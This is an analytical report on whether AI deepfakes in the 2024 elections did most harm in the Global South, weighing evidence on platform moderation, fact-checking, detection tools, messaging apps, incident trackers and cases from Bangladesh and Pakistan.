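# Did 2024 election deepfakes do most harm in the Global South?

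## The claim, who made it and what would prove it

More than 50 countries, with over two billion eligible voters, held elections in 2024. It was the first big election year since generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images, audio or video, became cheap and easy to use. Much of the worry beforehand was about deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. News coverage tended to focus on the American and European elections, but several campaigners, researchers and journalists thought the danger was greater in the Global South, a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America and most of Asia.

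In the strongest version of their argument, social media companies spend their safety budgets in big markets and places with strict regulators. In other countries, they employ fewer moderators who know the local languages and support fewer fact-checkers. Fakes also spread through Telegram and WhatsApp, and WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, which means the company cannot read them in transit. A convincing fake released in one of those countries a few days before the vote will therefore reach more people, meet fewer corrections and do more damage than the same fake would in Ohio or Bavaria.

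A deepfake need not deceive anyone. *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes candidates in India who used deepfake audio and video of themselves to give voters a more personal message. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) separates hostile deepfakes from other AI portrayals of people, which are often made for purposes besides deception. Cheapfakes are misleading media made without AI, by cutting, relabelling or simple editing. They are very common in the Global South, according to WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024), and faulty software or untrained researchers can mistake them for AI work. A slowed-down video may do as much damage as a cloned voice, but that damage is not evidence of harm from deepfakes.

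"Global South" is the loosest term in the claim, and some campaigners prefer "global majority". It includes Mexico, which has a certified fact-checking organisation that works with Meta, and Rwanda, which may not. It also differs from "everywhere outside the US and EU", since Taiwan and Belarus are outside both but are not usually counted as Global South. One of the best-known cases happened in the supposedly protected EU, in Slovakia, where a fake audio recording smeared a leading candidate two days before the September 2023 vote.

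### Forecasts and findings

The claim predates the deepfake scare and began as a complaint about how little tech companies spent on safeguards. Its main organised source is the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, an alliance of more than 200 organisations and experts convened by the campaign group Digital Action. Shortly before the coalition launched its campaign on 15 September 2023, *Five Asks from Global Coalition for Tech Justice to Big Tech Companies*, a post on the Open Government Partnership's site for government reformers, argued that underinvestment in past years "could have contributed" to misinformation, with "disproportionate harms in global majority countries". This statement is hedged and concerns earlier elections and misinformation in general. The post also openly described a strategy of using pressure from media and elites in the US and EU to push companies into spending more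 elsewhere. Misbar (2023), a fact-checking outlet that later signed the coalition's demands, reported the warning the same month.

Those demands appear in the Global Coalition for Tech Justice's *Campaign asks for the 2024 Year of Democracy campaign*. The coalition wanted safety spending "proportionate to risk, not market size", and complained of a "gross inequity" between the billions invested in protecting US elections and the neglect of global majority countries. None of the ten demands mentions deepfakes or AI.

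In January 2024 Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, founder of the Tech Global Institute, a think tank on technology policy in the Global South, argued in Context's *Are social media platforms ready for record elections in 2024?* (2024) that platforms lacked the resources to look after elections properly. They had laid off staff, she said, and new regulations were absorbing the people who remained. She predicted that this shortage would "disproportionately impact the Global South." The reporter's summary, not Diya's quote, listed AI tools alongside layoffs and new laws as things that could hurt poorer countries more. Two other experts in the article described how this could happen. Nuurrianti Jalli of Oklahoma State University pointed out that moderation software works poorly with local nuance and languages other than English, and she expected the US election and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine to draw attention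 away from other countries. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the digital rights group Access Now faulted the companies for failing to engage with civil society and for publishing too little in local languages.

Another version of the claim concerned the law. Fortune (2024) reported in March that the EU already obliged platforms to reduce the risk of election manipulation, while the rest of the world was "a lot further behind". However, the EU's rule on labelling deepfakes would not take effect in time for its own parliamentary elections in June.

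On 14 June 2024 the coalition used stronger language in an appeal to advertisers, the Global Coalition for Tech Justice's *Join us in Calling for Big Tech to Protect People and Elections* (2024), which gave four examples of harm. In Indonesia, it wrote, AI-generated content had "helped an alleged human rights abuser become president". The coalition offered no evidence that such content had affected the result and did not specify which content it meant. Fortune had described one AI tool in the campaign of the winner, Prabowo Subianto. It was an app with which supporters made pictures of themselves beside him. That may have been good campaigning, but supporters who make such pictures know they are false. The coalition did not mention AI in its other three examples, which were a hate campaign against women in Pakistan, conspiracy theories about vote rigging in South Africa and voters in Mexico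 confused about how to mark a ballot.

Assessments made after the votes differ. CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation that signed the coalition's appeal, published an article arguing that AI was undermining electoral integrity in Africa, in part because many people have limited skills for checking what they see. One of its main examples, a Rwandan network that posted pro-government messages, involved text from language models rather than deepfakes. CIVICUS (2025), a worldwide alliance of civil society groups, concluded that the widely feared "deepfake election" did not happen, but that cheapfakes, synthetic media and recommendation algorithms together were still eroding trust. Bot Populi concluded in the headline of its review of the year's elections that AI had shaped them but not determined them.

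The most sceptical of these assessments is *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It argues that AI's influence on the 2024 results was overestimated, because mass persuasion is hard by any means and because party loyalty, identity and economic circumstances influence voters more than any one piece of content. But the essay covers only broadly democratic systems, and much of its field evidence comes from American campaigns, so it is a good reason to doubt dramatic claims about elections in Brazil but a weaker one for a country like Belarus.

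Adrienne Goldstein, who tracked election deepfakes for the German Marshall Fund, came closest to a comparative finding. She told Linzer and colleagues that AI content had had a clear impact in specific instances around the world, even if none occurred in the US election. That would support part of the claim, but a few instances outside one country don't establish a general difference between the Global South and the West, and her comparison leaves out Europe.

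### Rest of World's tracker

People who make the claim often cite the 2024 AI Elections Tracker, a database from Rest of World, a nonprofit publication that covers technology outside the West. The tracker launched on 16 April 2024, with entries going back to January. Victoria Turk, Rest of World's features director, explained the method in *How Rest of World Tracks AI Use in 2024 Elections* (2024), an interview published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

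Contributors in individual countries looked for examples of AI in or around their own elections and pitched them to the editors. They then investigated who had made each one and why, what tools they had used, and how it was spreading. To check whether AI was involved, they used detection software, which Turk did not consider foolproof, and consulted researchers and local fact-checkers. Sometimes they could tell through ordinary reporting, such as checking whether the people in a picture had been at that place at that time. Readers could also submit examples, and a few did on the first day, though Linzer and colleagues found that public submissions to such projects generally stayed minimal.

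The tracker recorded uses of AI in elections whether or not they were harmful. It included the AI video speech that Imran Khan's party made for him while he was in prison in Pakistan, a chatbot "candidate" that the Belarusian opposition created because a human one would have been in danger, and many jokes and pieces of fan art. "We're not taking a view on whether this is good or bad," Turk said. The tracker's introduction, which beSpacific's *2024 Election Trackers* reproduces, describes its contents as the "most noteworthy incidents" of AI content made to mislead, confuse or entertain voters. Linzer and colleagues, who reviewed eight trackers, likewise describe it as a selection of examples rather than a comprehensive database.

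Turk also said that Rest of World does not cover North America and Western Europe. The tracker can therefore show that a certain kind of fake appeared in Indonesia or Mexico and how people there used it, but not that either country had more of them than the United States, because nobody was collecting the American ones in the same way. Ranking the countries inside the tracker would also be unreliable. At launch most entries came from Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh, which Turk said was because those countries had already voted.

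Detection errors also make the claim harder to prove. Diya, who had forecast the disproportionate impact in January, warned in WIRED later in 2024 that unreliable software tends to flag genuine content from outside the US and Europe as AI-made, with "a huge risk" of inflated numbers. The same software also labels some fakes as authentic, so it is unknown whether the errors raise or lower the count overall.

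Rest of World did not make the comparative claim in these accounts of its own project, so those who cite the tracker as proof of special harm in the Global South are claiming more for it than its makers did. Turk compared only attention, saying that Western outlets were looking less at elections in Latin America, Africa and Asia. That neglect is a good reason to build a tracker, but it isn't evidence of where the damage was greatest. Looking back on the year in December 2024, Michael Zelenko of Rest of World told Linzer and colleagues that the project had rarely come across material that was "actually intended to deceive". He thought AI had made misinformation cheaper without having the "global destructive effect" that people had expected, though it had made the information space "louder and noisier and trashier" and had damaged people's faith in what they see.

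### Four links in the argument

Spelled out, the claim needs all of the following to be true:

1. Protection: voters in the Global South had weaker fact-checking and moderation than voters in the US and EU.
2. Exposure: more of them met deepfakes as a result.
3. Harm: the deepfakes they met did damage.
4. Comparison: the damage exceeded what deepfakes did in the US and EU.

Weak protection against deepfakes doesn't prove that they did most harm in the Global South, although most of the people quoted above argued as if it did. A country may have hardly any moderators and also hardly any deepfakes, because nobody there bothers to make them or because relabelling an old photograph is free and works well enough.

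Evidence about protection comes from audits of what companies promised in each country, as in Mozilla's audit of platform commitments, how many moderators they employ for each language, and which fact-checkers they pay. Evidence about exposure comes from measuring prevalence, the share of all content in a defined sample that is AI-made or deceptive. A list of incidents can't show prevalence because it leaves out the rest of the content. The companies hold most of the relevant data, and Meta further limited access on 14 August 2024 by closing CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to follow viral posts on Facebook and Instagram (TIME, 2024). Because WhatsApp is encrypted, researchers have two main ways to study what circulates there. Tiplines are phone numbers to which people forward suspicious messages for checking, so they collect only what somebody already doubted. In data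 donation, users agree to share their own chats with identities removed, which gives a fairer picture of ordinary traffic, but only among the people who agree.

Harm comes in at least three kinds, and each needs its own proof. Harm to votes means that a fake changed how people voted or whether they voted, which is hard to prove. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an experiment in which about two million persuadable American voters received political advertising for eight months. The researchers found differences in turnout that were too small to distinguish from zero in a smaller study. The fact that a fake circulated shortly before a close result is therefore weak evidence that it decided the result. Controlled experiments and voter surveys can provide stronger evidence.

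A well-documented case report alone is enough to establish harm to a targeted person, because a candidate whose face somebody has put into a sexual video suffers whether or not she wins. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, found that demeaning and non-consensual AI content in the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico fell disproportionately on female and LGBTQIA+ candidates. This finding covers only those two countries, so it doesn't show whether candidates there suffered more than candidates in the US or Europe.

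Harm to trust is the hardest to measure, because it builds up gradually and incident trackers record single events. Part of it is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Linzer and colleagues give two examples. In 2023, an Indian politician blamed AI for three damaging recordings, although experts judged at least two of them authentic. In 2024, a candidate for governor of North Carolina hinted that AI was behind reports of his offensive posts. Researchers could use repeated surveys to find out whether trust fell and experiments to test whether deepfakes were the reason.

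To compare the Global South with the rest of the world, researchers would have to use the same measure of harm, the same period and the same definition of a deepfake for both. They would also have to decide whether "more harm" means more in total or more risk to each voter. India alone has more eligible voters than the US and the EU combined, so the Global South could suffer more total harm even if each voter there faced a smaller risk. The argument from weak protection is about the risk to each voter, so a fair test would have to compare that risk.

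## Were fact-checking and moderation weaker outside the US and EU?

Fact-checking and moderation were mostly weaker outside the US and EU in 2024, though the evidence is patchier than campaigners suggest. Some Global South countries had protections that the US and EU lacked.

### Platform policy

The main evidence on platform policy is an audit by Odanga Madung, a Kenyan journalist and researcher. Mozilla (2024), the foundation behind the Firefox browser, published it that February. Madung reviewed more than 200 election announcements that Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X made between 2016 and 2023, covering 27 countries. Of the 197 measures aimed at a particular place, at least 62% applied only to the US or Europe.

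The companies also took different kinds of measures. In the US and Europe they concentrated on political advertising, while elsewhere they mostly announced changes to content moderation, even as they laid off many of the staff responsible for it. Some announcements looked copied. Those for Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia closely resembled one another, and Brazilian researchers found that TikTok's policy for Brazil's 2022 election was carried over from the American one and dealt with mail-in voting, which Brazil does not have. Madung also found that platforms were more likely to act in a Global South country if its election coincided with an American one.

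Counting announcements is a crude way to measure protection, because an advertising ban and a short literacy campaign may each count as one measure. A company can also announce a rule and never enforce it, or enforce one that it never publicised. Few announcements mentioned money, and those that did left it unclear which projects received it. American and European journalists and regulators press companies for public commitments, so some of the gap may reflect publicity rather than protection. Madung did find digital literacy programmes in 23 of the 27 countries and fact-checking initiatives in 21. Still, a policy on mail-in voting for a country that doesn't have it suggests that nobody checked whether it applied there.

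Moderator numbers and removal times would be better evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each EU language, but they have no such duty for Amharic or Tagalog. In *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a report for CIVICUS, Van Damme (2025) found that most information about the platforms' preparations for 2024 came from the platforms themselves, and that only Meta released any account of how well its measures had worked. The claim that moderation was weaker outside the US and EU therefore rests on what companies promised, what they copied and whom they laid off, with very little direct evidence about enforcement.

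### Fact-checking and Meta's change of course

Meta pays outside organisations to check posts on its platforms and labels those they find false. A country can be covered by this fact-checking and still benefit little from it. For Liberia's 2023 election, for example, Meta relied on fact-checkers based outside the country. Eric Mugendi and Rabiu Alhassan, who studied that election for Mozilla, concluded that the checks lacked local insight.

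On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and introduce Community Notes, in which ordinary users write the corrections. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, describes the process in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Contributors propose notes and rate one another's. An algorithm looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, and Meta publishes those that score high enough. The US fact-checking programme closed that spring, so Facebook now has professional fact-checkers in Mexico but not in the US. Both countries had them during the 2024 elections. The change affects only labels. In *Community Notes PAO*, Meta writes that it still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

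How much American users lost depends on how well Community Notes work. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on only 3.0% of them. The figure for X's similar system was 20.5%. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the old programme did. Mantzarlis thinks both can be true because volunteers choose different posts from the ones professionals would. One bureau's output is a small sample, but it includes election rumours, and one of the posts without a note falsely claimed voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

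Meta renewed its fact-checking contracts outside the US for 2026 with less money, according to press reports that the Oversight Board cited in a March 2026 opinion. The Board advised Meta to keep Community Notes out of countries with repressive governments, organised disinformation networks or armed conflict, and to delay them where it could not handle the local languages. Several people who wrote to the Board said that non-English notes on X are far less likely to be rated or published.

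On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing the system in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. The Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) reports that during the test the public will see no notes and fact-checking will continue. Brazil is not included, and Meta has set no date for the switch. Nicaragua and Venezuela are included and seem to be the sort of country the Board had in mind, although Meta has not launched notes there yet. Within a day, the Board urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). If Meta goes ahead, much of Latin America will, like the US, have notes instead of fact-checkers.

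### Detection tools

Fact-checkers who receive a suspicious clip need a way to tell whether AI made it. Since March 2023, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, has run a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. Drawing on its cases, anlen and Wojciak (2025) describe in *TRIED* a "detection equity gap" between what detection tools can do in principle and how useful they are where people most need them.

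Detection tools look for fine traces that AI software leaves in a file. Social media and messaging apps compress files, and repeated sharing compresses them further, which can wipe out those traces. A video that seemed to show the Philippine president taking cocaine was too low-quality for the tools to assess.

Detectors are also trained on a narrow range of examples. Popular training sets consist largely of white faces, and many tools learned mainly from English or Spanish speech or from people talking straight to the camera. In one Sudanese case, the tool could not process the local language. In Ghana, a politician's dark skin and the video's heavy compression together hindered the analysis. Some tools instead compare a clip with verified recordings of the same person, but that failed for a Venezuelan journalist because few such recordings existed.

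Good detection tools are also hard to access. They often cost money, and one fact-checker complained that a voice tool required programming in Python. Free tools can mislead users. Journalists in Mexico ran a genuine photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, including one that the genuine photograph was manipulated. The WITNESS experts, who had better tools, reached a firm conclusion.

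WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases its experts analysed gave no reliable result. That failure rate is high, but people send WITNESS the clips they could not resolve themselves, and nobody has collected a comparable set of hard cases from the US or EU. Compression and background noise also make detection less reliable everywhere.

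Controlled tests are a better guide to the regional difference, which is smaller and less consistent than the cases suggest. The most relevant is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), which used a collection of fakes that circulated that year. After extra training on part of the collection, audio detectors were 7.21% less accurate on speech in other languages than on English, while background music lowered their accuracy by 17.94%. Image detectors showed no significant difference by skin colour, but they did so badly overall that a real difference might not have shown.

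The languages that deepfake detectors handle poorly are not all from the Global South. In *SpeechFake* (2025), the performance of detectors trained only on English and Chinese dropped most noticeably on French and Hindi. *DeepFense* (2026) compared 23 languages and found that German was the hardest for every system with one set of training data, while Swahili was difficult for only one family of models with another. The gap depends on the training data, which covers rich countries' languages best, so the Global South probably does fare worse on average. But German fact-checkers can't assume that the software works for them either.

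The language gap in audio detection may be closing. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025) see a move towards models that work equally well across languages, although the tools were still less accurate that year on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, which were missing from their training data. In several of WITNESS's cases, experts also did not know the local language or context, so they had to rely on the tools' results alone and could not spot mistakes. For video, the political deepfakes that researchers use for testing come mostly from the US, and *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) notes this limitation in its own benchmark.

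### WhatsApp and Telegram

A fake video of a candidate posted in a WhatsApp group can reach up to 1,024 members. The sender's phone encrypts the video and only the members' phones can decrypt it, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, cannot label or remove it as it could a public Facebook post. Members can then forward the video to relatives, neighbours or a church group, and those messages are encrypted too.

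WhatsApp slows this down without reading messages. A user can forward a message to at most five chats at a time, and if it was already a forward, only one of the five can be a group. Once a message is at least five forwards away from its original sender, the app labels it "forwarded many times" and limits forwarding to one chat at a time. The app counts the forwards on the user's phone. But saving a video and uploading it again resets the count, and the label doesn't show whether a message is fake, only that it has been forwarded many times. The company does see some content, because the app sends it the most recent messages when a recipient reports a chat.

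Telegram differs in that its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted; only its optional "secret chats" between two people are. Groups can have 200,000 members, and channels, through which one sender broadcasts to subscribers, have no upper limit. Many channels are public, and Telegram has no comparable limit on forwarding. A fake can therefore reach a huge audience in one step, but in a public channel outsiders can see it, and encryption does not prevent the company from taking it down.

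Encrypted chats escape content moderation in every country. WhatsApp has the same encryption and forwarding limits in Nigeria as in France, so the regional difference is in how much people rely on the app. Mozilla points to WhatsApp's large user base in Nigeria, Brazil and India, and to how political parties have learned to use it. Before India's 2019 election, according to the researcher Divij Joshi, parties bought voters' personal details from data brokers and set up WhatsApp groups for different types of voter. But WhatsApp is also the everyday messaging app in Germany, Spain and Italy. Reliance on it therefore separates these countries in the Global South from the United States much more than from the EU, which weakens an argument that treats the US and EU as one protected bloc.

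Tiplines are the main way for fact-checkers to reach these chats, and India built one specifically for deepfakes. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened its WhatsApp number in March 2024, less than a month before voting began. Raina, who heads the unit, describes its procedure in *Year of elections*. A user forwards a suspicious audio or video file to the number, with a bot guiding them. Staff review the file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. If at least three tools indicate AI manipulation, the unit asks forensic specialists to analyse the file. It then publishes a report, sends it to the user and shares its findings with 12 media organisations that fact-check in several Indian languages.

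Few countries had anything as specialised as this unit, and it is the best counter-example to the idea that the Global South was defenceless. But it was small. In its first months the tipline received hundreds of different files, in a country with more than 900 million eligible voters. A correction goes to the person who had doubts, and it reaches the group where the fake is spreading only if that person posts it there. The unit also had the same technical limits as everyone else. Raina found AI-generated speech harder to identify when somebody had mixed in noise or music.

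### National rules and political context

Governments and election authorities can do some of what platforms neglect. Before South Africa's 2024 election, its electoral commission made an agreement with Google, Meta and TikTok. Van Damme writes that the companies promised to promote reliable election information, strengthen moderation and provide direct channels for reporting harmful content, and that local fact-checkers and Real411, a public complaints platform, were also involved. She does not name X among the companies. She describes the terms but gives no figures for how many reports led to removals, so the agreement shows little more than that the commission had access to the companies.

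In February 2024 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes in campaigning, whether they harm or help a candidate, and ordered campaigns to label other AI-made content. Candidates who break the ban can lose their registration or, if they have won, their office. Neither the US federal government nor the EU had an equivalent rule in force that year. The ban applied to Brazil's October municipal elections, but International IDEA still found demeaning AI content about female and LGBTQIA+ candidates there. Brazil's ban is unusual in the Global South. Van Damme writes that many countries there have no specific law on synthetic media, and that those with such laws often risk criminalising free expression.

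Van Damme's comparison of Namibia, Ecuador, Singapore and Germany is the most direct attempt to work out what makes a country vulnerable. She assessed each country's political institutions, society, economy and digital environment, and the behaviour of those who spread disinformation. In Namibia, the notable fakes were cheapfakes that attacked Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, now the president, as unfit for office because she is a woman. In Ecuador, AI content was one part of a wider information war, made worse by violence, corruption and bots. Singapore has some of the world's most advanced rules on deepfakes, but its government can use such powers to limit debate as well as lies. Germany did best, which Van Damme credits to strong fact-checking and EU law. She concludes that media freedom, trust in electoral institutions and the strength of civil society matter more to a deepfake's impact than its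 technical quality.

It is plausible that political context matters most, and the Namibian case supports this, since crude fakes were enough to exploit an existing prejudice. But the four countries differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Germany is richer than Namibia, with more newsrooms and older institutions, and any of these might explain its result. EU law can't fully explain it, because the AI Act's labelling rule for deepfakes had not taken effect when Germans voted in February 2025. If political context does matter most, the scarcity of fact-checkers and moderators is a poor guide to where deepfakes did most damage. Singapore has strong rules but a weak free press, while Namibia has few rules and a comparatively free press.

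## Counts of incidents and the best-known cases

Trackers that cover both regions list no more deepfakes from the Global South than from the US and EU, although we would expect them to list more if weaker protection led to more deepfakes. The United States ranks first or joint first wherever the published figures allow a ranking, but that may only reflect where journalists were looking.

### What the trackers counted

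The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, made the broadest count. Its *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and records 215 incidents. India and the US had 30 each, according to Van Damme, and a fifth of the countries had none. The panel set out to include every political use of generative AI that the media reported, from cloned voices to software for targeting voters.

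Van Damme mistakenly describes these as 215 cases of deepfake disinformation. By her own summary, 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial. The panel classed 69% of all incidents as harmful, but IPIE (2025) explains in its press release that this is how they "were portrayed", and that the effect on any particular election remains difficult to measure. The 69% is therefore a finding about how AI use was described, for instance by journalists, and not a measure of its effects.

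The German Marshall Fund (GMF) counted more narrowly. Its *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* reports 133 deepfakes in 30 countries. The tracker, *Spitting Images*, starts in September 2023 and covers only AI-made audio, video and images, according to its method page. A fake was included only if it attracted international media coverage or a fact-check, and a report in a small local outlet needed a second source. Fakes with the same story counted as one. GMF staff relied mainly on English-language media, with some exceptions for countries that such media neglect.

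GMF found 36 deepfakes about the 2024 US election and 4 about the British one. This comparison between two rich countries has no direct bearing on the Global South. But the US cases make up more than a quarter of the whole list, which makes it harder to use the list as evidence that the problem lay elsewhere.

Neither count separates deceptive fakes from the rest in a way that allows a regional comparison. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, came closer in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED's list of known AI uses in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Of the 22 uses by campaigns, 19 were attempts to improve campaign material.

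Their spreadsheet, Princeton University's *WIRED data*, gives a country for nearly every case. Africa, Latin America and Asia (excluding Taiwan and Turkey) account for 29 cases, of which 16 were deceptive. The US and individual EU countries account for 30, of which 13 were deceptive. The deceptive share is somewhat higher in the Global South, 55% against 43%, but the numbers are so small that recoding three or four cases would remove the difference. Cases classed as not deceptive can also be harmful. Kapoor and Narayanan put a pornographic deepfake of the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in that category.

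Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, merged the data of two prominent trackers and sorted the uses into seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. These categories describe the variety of uses better than a single harm score would, but the merged data still omit any fakes missing from both trackers.

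Two further counts, each of a single country, show how much the totals depend on how researchers search. Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon went through 1,536 news articles about India from the first half of 2024 and found 62 AI-related cases. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working* describes an American archive that reached 71 examples, partly because the team searched Meta's and Google's advertising libraries by hand for a small "digitally created" label.

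| Count | What it includes | US | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIE | All political uses of generative AI in media reports | 30 | 30 |
| GMF | AI audio, video and images with wide coverage or a fact-check | 36 | – |
| Princeton University coding of WIRED's list | Known AI uses in 2024 elections | 24 | 10 |
| Dhanuraj and colleagues | AI cases in Indian election news | – | 62 |
| Brookings | News reports and labelled advertisements | 71 | – |

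### Reporting bias and population

Suppose two countries each have 20 election deepfakes, and the press reports 60% of them in one country and 10% in the other. A tracker that relies on press reports will list 12 for the first country and 2 for the second, so the first will look six times as badly affected even though both had the same number. Dividing each count by its reporting rate would correct the error, but calculating that rate requires finding the fakes that nobody reported.

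There are signs that press coverage affected the counts of incidents in 2024. The *AI/Democracy Initiative*, a project of the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), searched the news in six countries with the same media-monitoring tool. The US had the most articles and the most incidents, and South Africa had the fewest of both. Heavier coverage may have turned up more incidents, but more incidents may also have led to heavier coverage, and the figures can't be used to tell these effects apart. DGAP warns of selection bias, particularly for fakes that stayed on social media. Van Damme lists thin press coverage, low internet use and limits on free expression among the reasons why some countries had few incidents or none.

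The bias probably does hide fakes from the Global South, as campaigners could fairly argue, so the counts can't refute their claim that deepfakes did most harm there. But the bias isn't evidence for the claim, because it doesn't show how many fakes were missed. Madagascar, which is among the countries with the fewest recorded incidents, may have had 20 more that no tracker picked up, or none.

Adjusting for population also changes the ranking. India had more than 900 million eligible voters in 2024 and the US had roughly 240 million, so the 30 incidents IPIE counted in each country amount to about 3 per 100 million voters in India and between 12 and 13 in the US. Even with the 62 cases that Dhanuraj and colleagues found, India's rate is only about 7. However, incidents per voter is a poor measure of risk, since a video watched by ten million people counts the same as one watched by a few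 dozen. Trackers seldom record how many people saw each deepfake, and without that information neither ranking can show where a voter was more likely to see one.

### Why deception was rarer than expected

Kapoor and Narayanan think AI matters little because false content was already cheap and the people who want it already have plenty. They estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI in each of the 39 deceptive cases. They assumed a voice actor would charge $200 an hour to imitate either Joe Biden or a candidate in Bangladesh, so their estimates are of little use for judging local budgets, though local actors may well charge less.

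The News Literacy Project found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI content in the US election. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheapfakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. Different people made these counts with different methods, so the order of the three countries may be accidental. Still, if weak protection had drawn deepfakes in particular to poorer countries, one would expect lower ratios in India and Bangladesh than in the US.

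For *Generative Propaganda*, researchers interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The Indian interviewees also included influencers and political consultants who made generative propaganda. The researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flattered or attacked the politician.

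- Soft fakes are obvious and flattering, such as images of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, with religious iconography.
- Auth fakes are hidden and flattering, and the politician has authorised them. Dubbed speeches are an example.
- Deep roasts are obvious and hostile, for instance opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure.
- Deepfakes, in the study's narrow sense, are hidden and hostile.

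The last group was small. Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and they often made the use of AI obvious because they feared prosecution or losing clients. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said he made one image deliberately cartoonish because people who accept the message "do not care whether the image is real". One AI entrepreneur added a visible watermark to his work after a scandal over a deepfake of an actress. Fact-checkers in India also saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial tool, after the company began charging a dollar a month, apparently because payment linked users to their names.

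Law and reputation may therefore restrain people where platforms don't, though the creators had an obvious interest in presenting themselves as careful, and the researchers interviewed none in Taiwan. These restraints also work poorly on foreign or anonymous accounts, which is a serious gap because IPIE could not trace 46% of its incidents to a source and attributed another 20% to foreign actors.

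The hostile deepfakes that did appear were mostly confined to short periods when people were unsure what was happening, such as the media blackout before a vote.

### False withdrawals and boycotts

Two of the clearest examples come from Bangladesh's election of 7 January 2024. Aman's *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election* describes videos in which two independent candidates, Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum, seemed to withdraw and endorse a rival. Somebody had animated still photographs of the women and added computer-generated voices speaking nearly identical words. The two Facebook pages that circulated the videos had opened on the same day.

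Raso, who fact-checked Nigar's case in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, found the video circulating on election day. The lips didn't match the words, and the voice didn't resemble hers. Comments such as "Good news" suggested some viewers believed it. Nigar's own pages, which had about 4,000 and 6,500 likes, posted denials, and she was photographed visiting polling centres.

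Nigar won by 66,149 votes to 43,491, according to The Daily Observer's *AL wins 3 seats, Ind 2 in Gaibandha* (2024), beating the man whom viewers of the video had been told to support. Begum lost. Someone who knew about only one of these cases might conclude either that the deepfake had cost Begum the seat or that such videos are useless. The two constituencies had about 720,000 voters between them, but there is no figure for how many saw either video. Aman adds that AI disinformation was not widespread in this election, and that other candidates faced the same lie through fake accounts and doctored news graphics.

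In Pakistan a month later, the fakes announced that the party of Imran Khan, the imprisoned former prime minister, was boycotting the election. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, found that an audio message in which Khan seemed to tell supporters to stay at home used an AI voice. Another fake featured Raja Basharat, a candidate backed by Khan's party. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani outlet, traced it to a video in which he had asked people to vote for him. One copy had nearly 130,000 views on X, according to Business Recorder's *Fractious Pakistan poll fertile ground for disinformation*, and Basharat called the video a deepfake. A spokesman for Khan's party said that it was urging people to vote. Somebody targeted a rival, Nawaz Sharif, in a similar way without AI, by reposting footage from 2007 in which he promised to sit out an earlier vote.

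Global Voices' *Pakistan’s general elections, AI, internet shutdowns and disillusionment* (2024) states that the boycott videos "disillusioned many voters". That may be true, but the article also describes existing distrust of the election commission, which could disillusion voters by itself. The government also suspended mobile networks on polling day, which makes any effect of the videos on turnout harder to detect. Full Fact's *Photos do not show Imran Khan voting from prison* notes that independents linked to Khan and his party won the most seats. They might have won more without the fakes, but the boycott clearly did not take hold on a large scale.

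### Borrowed celebrities and friendly cartoons

WIRED's three South African cases all involve famous Americans. The videos appear to show Donald Trump endorsing a South African party, Joe Biden threatening the country with sanctions, and the rapper Eminem endorsing an opposition party. Kapoor and Narayanan coded all three as deceptive. Their spreadsheet has no figures for reach, and the Eminem video is not known to have changed many votes. The content of South African WhatsApp chats is a better guide to how common such material was.

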